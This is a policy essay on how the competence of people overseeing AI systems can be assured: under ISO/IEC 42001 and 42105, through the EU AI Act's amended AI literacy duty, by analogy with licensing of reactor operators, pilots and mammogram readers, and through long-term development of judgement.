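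### Competence under ISO/IEC 42001

Organisations can also commit to ISO/IEC 42001, a standard that two international standards bodies published in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures through which an organisation controls how it develops or uses AI. An outside certification body can audit the organisation and issue a certificate. The standard is voluntary, but a customer can require certification in a contract.

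Clause 7.2 deals with competence. An organisation must:

- determine what competence people need if their work affects its AI performance
- ensure that these people are competent on the basis of suitable education, training or experience
- where applicable, take action to fill gaps and evaluate whether the action worked
- keep documents as evidence of competence.

The clause requires an organisation to work out what competence each job needs and ensure that people have it, so buying one course for everyone is not enough. The organisation must also check whether its training was effective, which Article 4 of the EU AI Act does not require. But the clause lets the organisation decide what competence means and how to evaluate it. The same general wording on competence appears in ISO's standards for managing quality and information security, so it was not written with AI overseers in mind.

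The company with the recruitment tool could pass an audit by showing that it followed its own procedure. It might write a job profile that requires recruiters to have two years' experience in hiring and "a working knowledge of the ranking tool". It might then give them a two-hour course that ends with a short quiz on the company's AI policy, which everyone passes, and file the CVs, attendance lists and quiz results. The auditor would compare these files with the profile and interview a few recruiters.

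Suppose one of those recruiters was given 200 ranked applications, without being told that the tool had misjudged 20 of them, and caught three of the 20, a detection rate of 15 percent. The company could still hold a valid certificate, because clause 7.2 does not require this exercise or set a minimum rate. The certificate covers the company's management system, and the auditor looks at a sample of records and does not certify each recruiter.

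Under the same clause, a more demanding company could define competence as catching at least 16 of the 20 planted errors while wrongly rejecting no more than 9 of the 180 correct rankings (a detection rate of 80 percent and a false override rate of 5 percent). It could test recruiters before they start, retest them when the supplier changes the model, and keep the scores as evidence. Both companies would receive a certificate to the same standard, so a customer or job applicant who wants to judge the oversight would have to ask for the competence criteria and test results.

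### ISO/IEC 42105 on human oversight

ISO/IEC 42105, still in draft in 2025, gives guidance specifically on human oversight of AI systems, which ISO/IEC 42001 covers only as part of a much wider management system. An organisation could use ISO/IEC 42105 when deciding what its overseers need to know and what powers and support to give them.

ISO/IEC 42105 is guidance, so it contains recommendations rather than requirements. A company can fail an audit under ISO/IEC 42001, but it could not breach ISO/IEC 42105 unless a contract or regulator made the recommendations binding. Unlike the planned European standard on human oversight, ISO/IEC 42105 also carries no presumption of conformity with the AI Act. An auditor could ask a certified company whether it had considered ISO/IEC 42105, but the company could keep its certificate if it had read the guidance and decided against testing its recruiters.

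## The case for leaving training to each organisation

One option is to let each organisation decide what its overseers must learn. Governments could still offer courses, examples and advice, but nobody outside the organisation would set a syllabus or a required level of competence. The European Commission took this approach to AI literacy in November 2025, when it proposed ending the duty that Article 4 of the AI Act places on organisations. The final amendment keeps a duty but drops the requirement to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy.

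### The arguments for flexibility

The training people need depends on how they use AI. A copywriter who asks a chatbot for slogans needs to know that it makes things up, while a recruiter needs to know which CVs the ranking tool misreads. The Commission argued in its November 2025 proposal that a "one-size-fits-all solution" does not suit every provider and deployer. A uniform requirement can also impose training on people who don't need it, as with the Texas course for public employees, which clerks must take even if they never use AI.

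But the original Article 4 already let organisations fit training to their staff and their uses of AI, so two companies could comply with entirely different courses. The Commission's argument is therefore stronger against a prescribed course than against the duty the Commission wanted to remove. The European Parliament and Council worded recital 8 of the final text more carefully. They dropped the phrase and objected instead to "stringent obligations" to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy, which they considered unsuitable for some organisations.

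AI tools can also change faster than official courses. A supplier can replace the model behind a recruitment tool overnight, and a syllabus that a ministry approved last year would still describe the old one. An employer can rewrite its own training within days, provided it notices the change. However, a rule can require new training after a change without prescribing the content, much as the Chinese standard for data annotators does when the labelling rules change.

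Employers also know the job. The head of a recruitment team knows which posts attract unusual CVs, which mistakes lead to complaints and which recruiters already understand statistics. But employers often lack knowledge of the system's faults, which the provider is more likely to have. The employer pays for the training and for the hours staff spend on it, so it may settle for less than job applicants would want.

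Finally, a legal duty can burden small firms most. Part of the cost of compliance is finding out what the law requires, which may cost a firm with ten employees as much as one with a thousand. If a lawyer charges €1,000 for the advice, the smaller firm pays €100 per employee and the larger one pays €1. Recital 8 refers to data that show an extra burden, "particularly for smaller enterprises".

### What the old duty cost

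The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which accompanied the proposal, gives the main figures. In September 2025 the Commission surveyed companies that had signed the AI Pact, a pledge to follow parts of the Act early, and received 44 responses. About 54 percent (20 of 37 answers) said they were already taking steps to improve staff's AI literacy, but that uncertainty about what the literacy duty required had caused them extra costs. Some 36 percent put the extra cost at up to €10,000 a year, and 17 percent at up to €50,000.

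Almost half the respondents had more than 750 employees, so the survey is weak evidence about small firms. The European Commission allowed for this when it estimated the savings. It reasoned that staff training costs larger companies more, and assumed an average extra cost of up to €1,000 per company. It multiplied this by the roughly 222,750 EU enterprises with ten or more employees that used AI to get €222.75 million a year. That is at least half the total saving the Commission expected from its changes to the AI Act.

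The €1,000 figure is an assumption. The calculation also leaves out firms with fewer than ten employees, which perhaps have the best claim to relief. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) calls the savings estimates for the whole legislative package "overly simplistic and one-sided".

The estimate also does not show what the €1,000 paid for. If companies spent it on legal advice and paperwork, their staff lose nothing when the duty ends. If they spent it on training they would not otherwise have given, the saving comes from cutting that training. Survey respondents blamed uncertainty, which suggests that some of the money went on advice and paperwork, but uncertain companies may also have trained more people as a precaution.

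Uncertainty is also a weak reason to abolish a standard, because a clearer standard would reduce that uncertainty. At a meeting the Commission held in September 2025, participants complained that regulators had wide discretion to decide what level of literacy was "sufficient". A rule with an agreed level for each kind of job would remove much of that discretion. Small firms seem to have wanted clarity more than exemption. According to the European Parliament's research service, they asked for guidance, support tools and simpler compliance rather than changes to the law. In a Commission panel of small and medium-sized firms, 30 percent named uncertainty about the AI Act's scope and rules as a difficulty, while 12 percent named a lack of resources.

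### How the duty survived

The Commission had never asked for a literacy duty. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, added Article 4 while negotiating the original Act, so the Commission's impact assessment did not cover it.

William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal Key AI Proposals* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the texts, shows that the November 2025 proposal would have required the Commission and member states to "encourage" organisations to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy. The proposal would have removed the organisations' own duty. The final text kept a duty on them but no longer requires a sufficient level of literacy.

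Connect Europe and GSMA, two telecoms industry associations, supported the Commission's change. In February 2026 the Council was working on a compromise that also relied on encouragement. The compromise added that public bodies should take European digital skills frameworks into account, and that employers' other training duties, such as the one in Article 26(2), would not change.

Some governments were not content with this change. In the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), Estonia argued that AI literacy is necessary for competitiveness and relevant to every role. It wanted public authorities to support organisations, especially small ones, instead of taking over their duty. Ireland asked for guidance on what the change would mean for member states and the authorities that enforce the Act.

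On 13 March, the Council adopted a negotiating position based on a purely voluntary model. Parliament wanted to keep the duty on organisations, in proportion to their activity, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Negotiators reached a deal on 6 May. A&O Shearman reports that they rejected the Council's model but did not adopt Parliament's more prescriptive wording. They settled on a duty of effort with public support, which is closer to Estonia's suggestion than to the Council's position. AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026), an article by a German learning platform, welcomed the outcome as a pragmatic adjustment.

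### Objections and replies

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the EDPS, which supervises the EU's own institutions, opposed the Commission's version. Their *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026) argues that providers and deployers should keep their duty to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy, because this duty helps raise ethical and social awareness of AI's benefits and risks. In their press release, they added that new duties on public authorities should "complement, not replace" those of organisations.

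The European data protection authorities also thought that encouragement alone would make the requirement less effective, according to Inside Privacy's *European data protection authorities issue joint opinion*. The final text partly meets this objection because organisations still have a duty, but the authorities also wanted to keep the required level.

The Commission's main reply was that the AI Act would still require deployers of high-risk systems to assign competent overseers. But the same package postponed that duty until December 2027 at the earliest. Until it applies, the duty does not protect a job applicant whose CV an AI tool misreads.

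Even after that date, the high-risk list will not cover every harmful decision. The EDPB and EDPS note, when discussing bias, that such a list can never be exhaustive. For example, an online shop might use AI to refuse refunds and have an employee check the refusals. This use is not on the high-risk list, so Article 26 does not apply, but an employee who misses a pattern of wrong refusals could cost thousands of customers money. Under the AI Act, only the weakened Article 4 deals with that employee's training.

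BEUC, the European consumer organisation, also criticised the reversal of the literacy duty, and the Standing Committee of European Doctors wanted to keep the duty to ensure a sufficient level of literacy. Trade unions, non-profit organisations and citizens who responded to the Commission's call for evidence warned more generally against lowering the protection in the Act.

Another complaint was that the Commission had not prepared an impact assessment. The Commission said its amendments were technical and offered no policy options that it could meaningfully compare. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, rejected this reasoning. The later negotiations support its objection, at least for Article 4, because the institutions argued over whether that article should contain encouragement, a duty of effort or a firmer duty. Even DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus a necessary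 pause to enable real simplification* (2026), from an industry association that had led calls for simpler rules, urged legislators to fix the timetable first and then "properly assess whether the AI Act works in practice".

### Whether organisations train people anyway

The case for flexibility assumes that organisations will train people without a fixed standard. The European Commission presents this as fact, writing that "companies do provide AI training even without a legal obligation" because they want to use AI responsibly and effectively.

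More than half of the companies that answered the AI Pact survey reported that they had worked on AI literacy before the law required it, which gives some support to leaving training to each organisation. But these companies had volunteered to follow the Act early, and many were large. A company that ignores AI regulation would be unlikely to sign the pact or answer the survey.

The Commission's repository of AI literacy practices contains more than 40 initiatives from companies and the public sector, which the AI Office collected through two surveys, according to data.europa.eu's *Helping citizens understand AI*. Velasco, Pal and Schneider (2026), in *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace*, a brief for the think tank Interface, find organisations of every size in the repository. Some have separate programmes for developers, administrators and legal staff. This suggests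 that small organisations can tailor training to different jobs without an official syllabus. It does not show how many do so, because the repository has very few examples compared with the 222,750 companies in the Commission's estimate, and organisations that describe their training publicly are probably among the better ones.

Other surveys show how quickly the need is growing. Velasco and colleagues cite these figures:

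- Nearly a quarter of European workers use AI for work tasks, according to a 2026 Commission publication.
- Among EU enterprises with ten or more employees, 20 percent used AI in 2025, up from 13.5 percent in 2024. The share was 55 percent among large enterprises.
- National shares ranged from 5.2 percent in Romania to 42 percent in Denmark.
- In a 2025 survey of employers by the World Economic Forum, 77 percent of firms planned to retrain staff or improve their skills so that they could work alongside AI.

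The first three figures measure use and the fourth measures plans, so none of them gives the share of workers who have had training. The difference between large and small companies is another reason to be cautious about the prediction. Large companies adopted AI early and often have training departments, so their behaviour may be a poor guide to what a firm of 15 people will do when it buys its first system.

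Governments can offer AI training to many people without requiring employers to provide it. Finland's free online course *Elements of AI*, launched in 2018, has had over a million learners worldwide, and the United Kingdom aims to train 10 million workers by 2030. British learners can earn a digital badge by taking short courses that the government has checked against a national benchmark. These programmes make it cheaper for a small firm to teach the basics, but a recruiter cannot learn from a general course how a particular tool handles two-column CVs.

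The share of all staff trained would be a misleading measure of training for human oversight anyway. Suppose three of a company's 200 employees review an AI system's ranking of job applicants. If 150 employees take an hour's course on writing prompts but the three reviewers miss it, the company can report that it trained 75 percent of its staff. If it instead gives only the reviewers two days of practice with misranked CVs, the figure is 1.5 percent. For a useful survey, researchers would have to identify the people assigned to oversee AI and ask what they learned and whether it covered the system they oversee. The AI Pact survey and the figures on AI use do not provide this information.

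It is also hard to tell what organisations would do if they were free to choose, because every provider and deployer in the EU has had some literacy duty since February 2025. The stricter duty has not had a fair test either. The Commission declared it a failure after nine months, on evidence about cost and uncertainty rather than about what staff knew. The weaker wording replaced it days before national authorities were due to begin enforcement. They have had only about four months to apply the new wording, so it is too early to judge how much training the weaker duty will produce.

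American experience suggests that a legal duty to train may achieve little by itself. Federal agencies must train the operators of high-impact AI, but they left the question about training blank for most high-impact uses. Someone who favours flexibility could take this as a sign that legal duties mainly produce paperwork, but it is equally consistent with the view that a duty needs a clear standard and someone to check that it is met.

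### Whether "AI literacy" is clear enough to act on

Velasco and colleagues have a different objection to both the old and the new Article 4. They argue that "AI literacy" is too vague to put into practice, because people apply the term to a schoolchild who learns about algorithms, an accountant who uses a chatbot and an operator who oversees a credit-scoring model. The amendment reduces employers' legal risk but does not specify what any of these people should know.

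They also doubt that companies left to themselves will teach the right things. Corporate training usually aims at productivity, so it shows people how to get good results from a tool, but an overseer needs to know how the tool fails and whom it can harm. The training market may not correct this, because the Commission requires no certificate and sellers can offer courses that look compliant without checking whether anyone learned anything.

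The proposed solution is a framework with three cumulative tiers. A person's tier depends on what they do with AI, rather than on their seniority or technical background.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | What they should understand | Evidence the organisation keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Everyone, including contractors | What AI is, which systems the organisation uses, and general risks such as invented facts | A record of awareness training or similar measures |
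| Operational | People whose role requires them to use AI | The limits and typical failures of their systems, how to check output, and when to pass a problem on | Training records for each system, and written reasons that link the training to roles and risks |
| Oversight | People who operate or oversee high-risk systems | How to recognise malfunction, bias and gradual loss of accuracy, and when and how to override the system | A documented assessment of competence, reviewed at least yearly or when the system changes |

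At the company with the recruitment tool, the receptionist would need only the baseline tier, a copywriter who relies on a chatbot would need the operational tier, and the recruiter would need all three. The company would list its AI systems and the people who use them, assign each person to a tier, train them, record what it did and why, and review the arrangement when roles or systems change.

The framework keeps much of what supporters of flexibility want, because the employer still chooses the courses and fits them to the job. It would also reduce the uncertainty that companies complained about. The extra paperwork could be light for a five-person firm with one chatbot, which could keep a one-line list and hold a short session. But because the tiers depend partly on the Act's legal categories, the employee who checks the AI's refund refusals would be in the operational tier. That employee's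 competence would not be assessed, even though the job is to catch the system's errors.

The oversight tier is harder to put into practice than the table suggests, because it calls for an assessment of competence but includes no agreed test or pass mark. Velasco and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has validated a way to measure whether workplace training improves understanding, and they found no published evidence that any literacy programme does what Article 4 requires. They want governments to commission such a measure before anyone introduces certificates, which for now would only make token compliance look rigorous. Until that measure exists, the recruiter's employer would write the test, mark it and decide whether someone who failed could keep reviewing applications.

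## The case for fixed qualifications and tests

If an employer writes its overseers' test, marks it and decides the consequences of failing, nobody outside the company knows how good those overseers are. Supporters of fixed qualifications want to take some of these decisions away from the employer. They argue that where a person is the safeguard against serious harm, the law should specify what that person must be able to do and require someone to check that they can do it, as it does in other safety work.

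Supporters of fixed qualifications and tests start from the reason for having an overseer. Gaube and colleagues describe the oversight that Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires as a way to reduce risks that technical safeguards cannot eliminate. If the law allows a risky system partly because a person will watch it, whether the system is acceptable depends partly on that person's ability. On this view, a regulator should check that ability rather than take the employer's word for it, as a lift inspector checks the brakes.

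Employers also have a reason to spend less on training, because much of the harm from a missed error falls on someone else. A job applicant screened by AI cannot choose a better reviewer or find out how many errors the assigned reviewer misses. Airline passengers know just as little about their pilot, but the law requires pilots to pass regular checks.

### Reactor operators

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses the people who operate American nuclear reactors. Candidates first take a written examination on reactor theory, thermodynamics and components (NRC, 1998). They then take a second written examination on their own plant and an operating test, part of it in a simulator. The plant's owner may draft the plant-specific parts, but the NRC approves them, and its staff conduct and grade the operating test.

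The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission must prepare and evaluate the examinations by published criteria that were in effect six months earlier, according to *Implementation*, a section of the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. A candidate who fails can apply again with a statement of additional training. According to the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), a candidate who passed only the written examination or only the operating test may ask to be excused from repeating it.

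eCFR's *Licenses* limits the operator's licence to one facility and to specified controls. The licence expires after six years, or sooner if the operator leaves the employer. To keep it active at a power reactor, the operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision, including a full tour of the plant, before working independently again.

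Operators must also requalify continuously, in programmes of up to two years each. They take an operating test every year and a written examination in each programme. The regulation lists 27 exercises, and operators must practise those that apply to their plant. Twelve of the 27 are annual, including a loss of coolant and a loss of electrical power, and the others are required every two years. In one exercise, which resembles the work of an AI overseer, the operator has to deal with a malfunction in an automatic control system that affects the nuclear reaction.

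If a nuclear reactor operator fails a repeat test, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) may require more training, and proof of it, before the operator returns to duty. *Renewal of Licenses and Requalification Requirements for Licensed Operators* (1994) ended the requirement that every operator pass an NRC-run examination before licence renewal. Plants now test their own operators under programmes the NRC approves, though the NRC can ask for copies of the tests or run its own.

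### Airline pilots

Airline captains have to prove their skill more often. They must have passed a proficiency check within the previous 12 months in the type of aircraft they are going to fly, according to LegalFix's *Proficiency checks*, a copy of the federal rule. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Proficiency checks* also requires them to have completed either a proficiency check or an approved course in a full flight simulator within the previous six months.

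Related rules cover practice between checks. A federal regulation republished on CustomsMobile requires recurrent ground and flight training in the particular aeroplane and crew position. eCFR's *Pilot qualification* requires flying experience within the preceding 90 days.

Pilots face a stricter consequence for failure than reactor operators do. A pilot who has not satisfactorily completed the required check or course may not serve, and the airline may not use them, even to cover a staff shortage.

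### Doctors who read mammograms

Doctors who read mammograms (X-rays of the breast) search many normal images for the few that show cancer, much as a person overseeing an AI system searches its output for rare errors. eCFR's *Quality standards* requires these doctors to have a medical licence and either certification in a suitable specialty or at least three months of formal training in mammography. They also need 60 hours of education in mammography and must normally have read at least 240 examinations under direct supervision within six months.

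After that, the doctor must read at least 960 examinations every 24 months and earn 15 education credits every 36 months. Before independently reading images from a new type of mammography, they need eight hours of training in it. Before working alone again, a doctor who has read too few examinations must read up to 240 under supervision, and one who lacks credits must earn them.

These personnel requirements are based on hours and readings, not mistakes. Certification bodies may test accuracy, but a doctor can qualify through the three months of training instead. Reading the minimum number of examinations also gives a doctor little experience of rare cases. If five in every 1,000 women screened have cancer, a doctor who reads 960 examinations over two years will see only about five cancers.

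| Occupation | What the rules check | How often | What happens after a failure or lapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor operator | Knowledge of reactors and of one plant; performance in an operating test | Operating test every year; written examination at least every two years | The NRC may require more training before a return to duty |
| Airline captain | Proficiency in one type of aircraft | Check every 12 months, plus a check or simulator course within six months | The captain may not serve |
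| Mammogram reader | Education, supervised practice and number of readings | 960 readings every 24 months; 15 credits every 36 months | Supervised readings or extra credits before working alone |

These regulations show that a state can set specific requirements for people in safety work and keep out those who do not meet them. They do not establish how much testing people contributes to the safety of reactors and airliners, because both industries also rely on backup equipment, strict procedures and accident investigations.

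All three sets of rules require some preparation specific to one plant, one type of aircraft or one type of mammography. An equivalent rule for AI would therefore require more than a general certificate in AI. For example, a person who reviews loan decisions would have to show that they can catch the errors made by the system their bank uses.

### Aviation's plans for staff who work with AI

In a March 2024 concept paper, the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, proposed that organisations determine which competencies each group of users needs to work with an AI system, and adapt their training to match. All staff, including top managers, should receive initial and recurrent awareness training, as should instructors, examiners and inspectors. Organisations that operate AI systems should also ensure that users' licences and certificates account for AI.

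Under the concept paper, a company applying for approval of an AI system should also identify the people who will use it and state what training, qualifications and skills it assumes they have. Suppose a tool warns air traffic controllers of possible collisions but sometimes gives false alarms in storms. If the company assumes that controllers can recognise these false alarms, the regulator can ask how it knows they can. The EU AI Act does not require the provider of a hiring tool to answer that question as directly.

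The concept paper is guidance and sets no pass mark for catching an AI system's errors. It also builds on licences that pilots and air traffic controllers already hold. Loan reviewers have no such licence, so legislators would have to create a new requirement.

In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) says that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. The person needs a clear and workable role, which includes training, responsibility, alerts, and ways to override the system and recover from failures. EASA suggests that regulators ask whether the role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations.

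EASA is still preparing binding requirements. In November 2025, it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. A second proposal will connect these specifications to existing aviation regulations, the agency told the trade publication Halldale for *Navigating the Runway*. Changes to the licensing rules would probably come at that stage.

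A draft of the next concept paper covers more advanced automation, where a person may supervise the operation remotely or not be present at all, according to EASA's (2026) announcement of the draft. If nobody watches the operation in real time, there are no front-line overseers to test, so any fixed qualification would have to cover the people who approve the system and monitor its record.

### From a job to a list of abilities

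A fixed test needs a list of things the overseer must be able to do. Article 14(4) of the AI Act gives only a general list, but a template by Gaube and colleagues can help make it specific. Users of the template first describe the task, including the AI system's known weaknesses, the risks and the people involved. They then describe who oversees the system, what those people can do, what authority and responsibilities they have, and how they monitor the system and intervene.

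The template covers three kinds of oversight separately because they require different skills. Real-time overseers correct individual outputs. Systemic overseers look at results over time and can have the system retrained or redesigned. Compliance overseers enforce legal and contractual duties.

Gaube and colleagues apply the template to a system that transcribes recorded job interviews and scores the applicants. Poor audio leads to transcription errors, especially when English is not the applicant's first language, and these errors can lower the score. A tool therefore warns the hiring manager of poor audio and high error rates, and the manager can disregard the score. A technician watches for shifts in the scores of different groups, and compliance officers judge whether reported problems are unfair. Filling in the template revealed a risk that two designated overseers would each leave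 a problem to the other.

The example is less specific about competence. It describes the manager as trained to assess applicants and use the system, but an examiner would need more detail to test this. Gaube and colleagues' conditions for successful monitoring and intervention provide some of it. The relevant information must be available, the overseer must notice it, interpret it correctly and be able to act on it, and the action must be feasible in the circumstances.

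Suppose a bank uses AI to recommend whether to grant personal loans, and an employee reviews every refusal before it goes out. Tests before launch found that the system sometimes merges the credit records of two people with the same name, and that it treats the uneven income of self-employed people as a sign of financial trouble. Applied to this job, the conditions could lead to the following requirements.

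| Condition | Requirement at the bank | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The information is available | The reviewer can open the credit record and bank statements behind the recommendation | Inspect the software |
| The reviewer notices the problem | The reviewer spots an address or date of birth that belongs to someone else | Give the reviewer a mixture of correct and merged records |
| The reviewer interprets it correctly | The reviewer can tell uneven but sufficient income from a real difficulty in repaying | Use files from self-employed applicants, and ask for reasons |
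| The reviewer can act | The reviewer can correct the record, change the decision and report a repeated fault, and has permission to do so | Use practice cases, and check the bank's written authorisation |
| The action is feasible | The reviewer has time to ask for a missing document | Compare workloads with the time that reviews take |

The reviewer's examination would focus on the second, third and fourth rows. It could measure the detection rate and the false override rate if it used realistic files, which are hard to produce. The first and last rows depend on the bank and would need separate rules.

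The list also shows what the reviewer does not have to learn. An analyst can compare refusal rates for men and women across thousands of loans, and a compliance officer can judge whether a difference breaks the law. If all three took the same AI exam, each would spend time on skills their job does not require.

An examination cannot establish everything in the template. Gaube and colleagues include an overseer's willingness to intervene, but a reviewer who is careful during an examination may approve every refusal on a busy day. The reactor rules partly address this by requiring supervisors or trainers to observe operators and systematically evaluate their performance. The bank could similarly recheck a sample of each reviewer's routine decisions.

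### New failures and frequent updates

Critics can object that these occupations are a poor model for AI. A regulator can list 27 exercises for reactor operators because engineers know a good deal about how reactors fail, but a bank with a new credit system has no such list. Gaube and colleagues point out that signs of trouble in AI may change over time or appear only in aggregated results, and that systems of several interacting models can behave unexpectedly. So a reviewer could pass a test on merged records and still miss the system's next fault.

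Regularly updating the test is part of the answer. Lectures for reactor operators must concentrate on subjects where examination results and the plant's own experience show a need. The bank could likewise add each fault it discovers to the reviewers' training and next test. New faults would always appear before the test covered them, so a pass would only show that the reviewer could catch the faults known at the time. The test would still be useful, because a known fault can harm many applicants before the supplier fixes it.

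Frequent updates create a related difficulty, because a supplier can replace a model between annual tests. The older professions have rules for such changes. Reactor operators must know about changes to the plant's design and procedures, and mammogram readers need training in each new type of mammography.

Halldale quotes EASA as saying that AI systems in certified environments may not continue to learn during operation, and that updates must go through a controlled and documented process. During that process, the organisation can decide whether its overseers need a new test. At the bank, a new screen layout might need only a short notice, while a new source of income data could justify retesting. One possible criterion, from the American memorandum M-25-21, is whether the change makes earlier training misleading.

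Controlling updates slows them down, including those that correct errors. A small lender that rents its credit system may also have no say in when the supplier changes it, so the law would have to require the supplier to give enough notice for the lender to retest its reviewers.

### Barriers to entry and the cost to small firms

A licence also keeps some people out of the job. If the law required a degree in computer science, the bank might have to reject an experienced loan officer who spots merged records better than most graduates. A shortage of licensed reviewers could make oversight worse, because each reviewer would have less time per case.

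These effects depend largely on what the law requires. The law could open the test to anyone, however they learned the job, and let candidates retake only the part they failed. The reactor licence would be a bad model in one respect, because it ends with the job, and a reviewer under the same rule would have to start again after changing employers. A two-part examination could reduce this problem by letting the reviewer keep a general qualification in credit review and take a shorter test on each new employer's system.

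Cost is a more serious problem for small organisations. Suppose a good test for one credit system costs €20,000 to develop. A lender with two reviewers would pay €10,000 per reviewer. But many faults come from the system itself, so its supplier could develop one test for all its customers. If 100 lenders shared the cost, each would pay €200, plus the cost of its reviewers' time and of testing for faults that arise from its own data.

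The supplier would have a reason to leave embarrassing faults out of the test. A regulator could approve the programme and keep the right to run its own examination, as the NRC does with reactor owners. That would cost public money, and the regulator would need staff who understand credit systems.

If a small lender's only reviewer failed the test, a rule like the one for pilots would require the lender to find a qualified replacement or decide loans without the system until the reviewer passed. Exempting small lenders would avoid this problem, but an applicant wrongly refused by a small lender may lose as much as one wrongly refused by a large bank.

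### Limiting and grading the tests

Testing everyone who uses AI at work would be expensive and mostly pointless, so supporters can propose tests only for high-risk uses, with stricter tests where the possible harm is greater. Canada's directive already bases officials' training requirements on the impact of a decision, and a legislator could do the same for tests.

EASA argues that the effort spent on assurance should depend on how much people rely on the AI system, not only on the amount of harm. It applies this to software tools, which may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their output. The same reasoning can apply to overseers. A reviewer whose mistakes nobody else will catch needs a stricter test than one whose decisions a second person checks from scratch.

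A graded scheme for banks might look like this:

- For a chatbot that explains opening hours, the law would require no test of the staff who monitor it.
- For small changes to overdraft limits, the bank would write and run its own test and keep the results.
- For mortgage refusals, the bank would run a test that the regulator had approved, with a minimum detection rate and a maximum false override rate. Reviewers would repeat it every year and after significant changes to the system, and anyone who failed would stop reviewing until they passed.

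Where a missed error could kill someone, an outside examiner could conduct the test, as the NRC does for new reactor operators.

Grading requirements by risk would give organisations a reason to understate the risk. Some American agencies have reclassified AI uses as not high-impact, and a bank could similarly describe its refusals as provisional because customers can appeal. The regulator would therefore have to check how banks classify their systems as well as how well their reviewers perform.

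## The case for developing judgement over years

A loan reviewer who passes a test on a system's known faults can still miss a new one, or approve a doubtful refusal because a manager wants the queue cleared. Some writers conclude that courses and tests about AI focus on the wrong things. They think oversight depends most on more general abilities: noticing the limits of one's own understanding, resisting pressure to agree, and weighing people's competing needs. People develop these abilities through education, practice and feedback, they say, but governance rules are written as if overseers already have them and include no support for developing them.

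One finding suggests that knowledge of AI is not enough. *SCAN* (2026), a framework for dividing tasks between people and generative AI, reports a finding by Fernandes and colleagues that people with higher AI literacy judged their own performance less accurately. This correlation does not show that lessons about AI cause the problem, but it gives no reason to expect that more lessons would solve it.

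In *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, Hallsworth objects that the EU AI Act does not address whether overseers will have the skills, attention or motivation for the job. The objection is partly fair. Article 26(2) does cover skills, but the Act has little on attention and nothing on motivation.

### Metacognitive readiness

Metacognition is the ability to monitor and regulate one's own thinking. *Metacognitive Readiness as a Missing Variable in AI Governance* (Ikram Chraibi Kaadoud, 2026) applies the idea to oversight. An operator with metacognitive readiness knows when they understand an output, when they are guessing, and when something else is swaying their judgement. Suppose a bank's system recommends refusing a loan and gives three reasons with percentages. Even if these seem to settle the case, a reviewer with this readiness notices that they could not explain the second reason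 to the applicant, and checks the bank statements.

Chraibi Kaadoud makes three claims and acknowledges that the evidence is stronger for some than for others. The first, that giving people accurate information does not reliably lead to good judgement, has the most support. In experiments by Bansal and colleagues (2021), for example, an AI system's explanations did not consistently improve the joint performance of people and AI, and sometimes made it worse. Such results are evidence against relying on documentation alone. They do not show that a lack of metacognition was the cause, because time pressure, poor design or weak subject knowledge could also explain why people misuse a good explanation.

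The brief's second claim is that no major regulatory framework includes criteria for overseers' metacognitive skills. This is nearly right. The EU Act's clause on automation bias and the NIST framework's outcome on operators' proficiency come closest, but neither specifies what metacognitive skill an overseer needs. Chraibi Kaadoud wants criteria specific to each field and role and considers them feasible, but acknowledges that no such framework exists yet.

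The third claim is a hypothesis based on findings in educational psychology that metacognitive skills vary with schooling, professional training, institutional culture and access to feedback. If this also holds for AI oversight, wealthy organisations may achieve real oversight while poorer ones comply only on paper. A large hospital can give its doctors time to discuss an AI tool's mistakes, but a rural clinic may have only one doctor. Chraibi Kaadoud knows of no study that has tested this hypothesis. The proposed remedy is a tiered path to compliance for organisations with fewer resources. That would spare the clinic impossible demands, but the AI used to treat its patients would still be overseen less well unless someone paid for the missing training.

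### Oversight as a well-being capacity

In *Beyond Procedural Compliance*, Xie and Cullen (2025) treat oversight much more broadly, as one use of "well-being efficacy". They use this term for a person's capacity to preserve agency, coherence and ethical clarity in complex and changing situations. It combines awareness of one's own thinking, critical evaluation of information, an understanding of long-term and indirect effects, and a sense of shared responsibility.

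Xie and Cullen's account is distinctive in its attention to human needs, some of which conflict or do harm. People bring their own desires and fears to AI systems, so an overseer must sometimes restrain what people ask of a system as well as correct what it produces. For example, a care home might use AI to monitor residents at night. The manager wants to save staff time, families want to prevent falls, and residents want privacy. An overseer who knows only how the sensors work can check the alarms, but on their account the overseer should also ask whether the home ought to film residents in their bedrooms at all.

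Xie and Cullen want education at every level to develop judgement. Schools would teach how digital systems shape perception and behaviour. Professional courses in fields such as healthcare and public administration would combine AI literacy with ethical reasoning, using realistic scenarios and group deliberation. Adults would keep learning as technology and norms change. Xie and Cullen argue that this would be cheaper and more durable than constantly revising rules, because good judgement remains useful when the technology changes.

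They give no cost figures, however, and the benefits would come slowly. A child who starts secondary school in 2026 will not review loan applications until the 2030s. The idea is also hard to put into law, because if oversight is a capacity that all of society should share, a regulator can't easily tell who has failed to provide it. Xie and Cullen acknowledge that their paper is theoretical, that tools to measure the capacity are still being developed, and that their emphasis on individual autonomy comes mainly from Western traditions.

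### Experience and age

If judgement takes years to develop, older staff might make better overseers. The World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment* (2026) comes close to making this argument. It cites a study of more than 32,000 scans in which radiologists overrode an AI tool in about 2 percent of cases, and nearly nine in ten of those overrides were right. It also cites a 2025 analysis in the journal *Intelligence*, which found that the mental functioning behind high-stakes decisions tends to peak between 55 and 60. The analysis also found that the people best suited to roles involving such decisions were rarely younger than 40 or older than 65.

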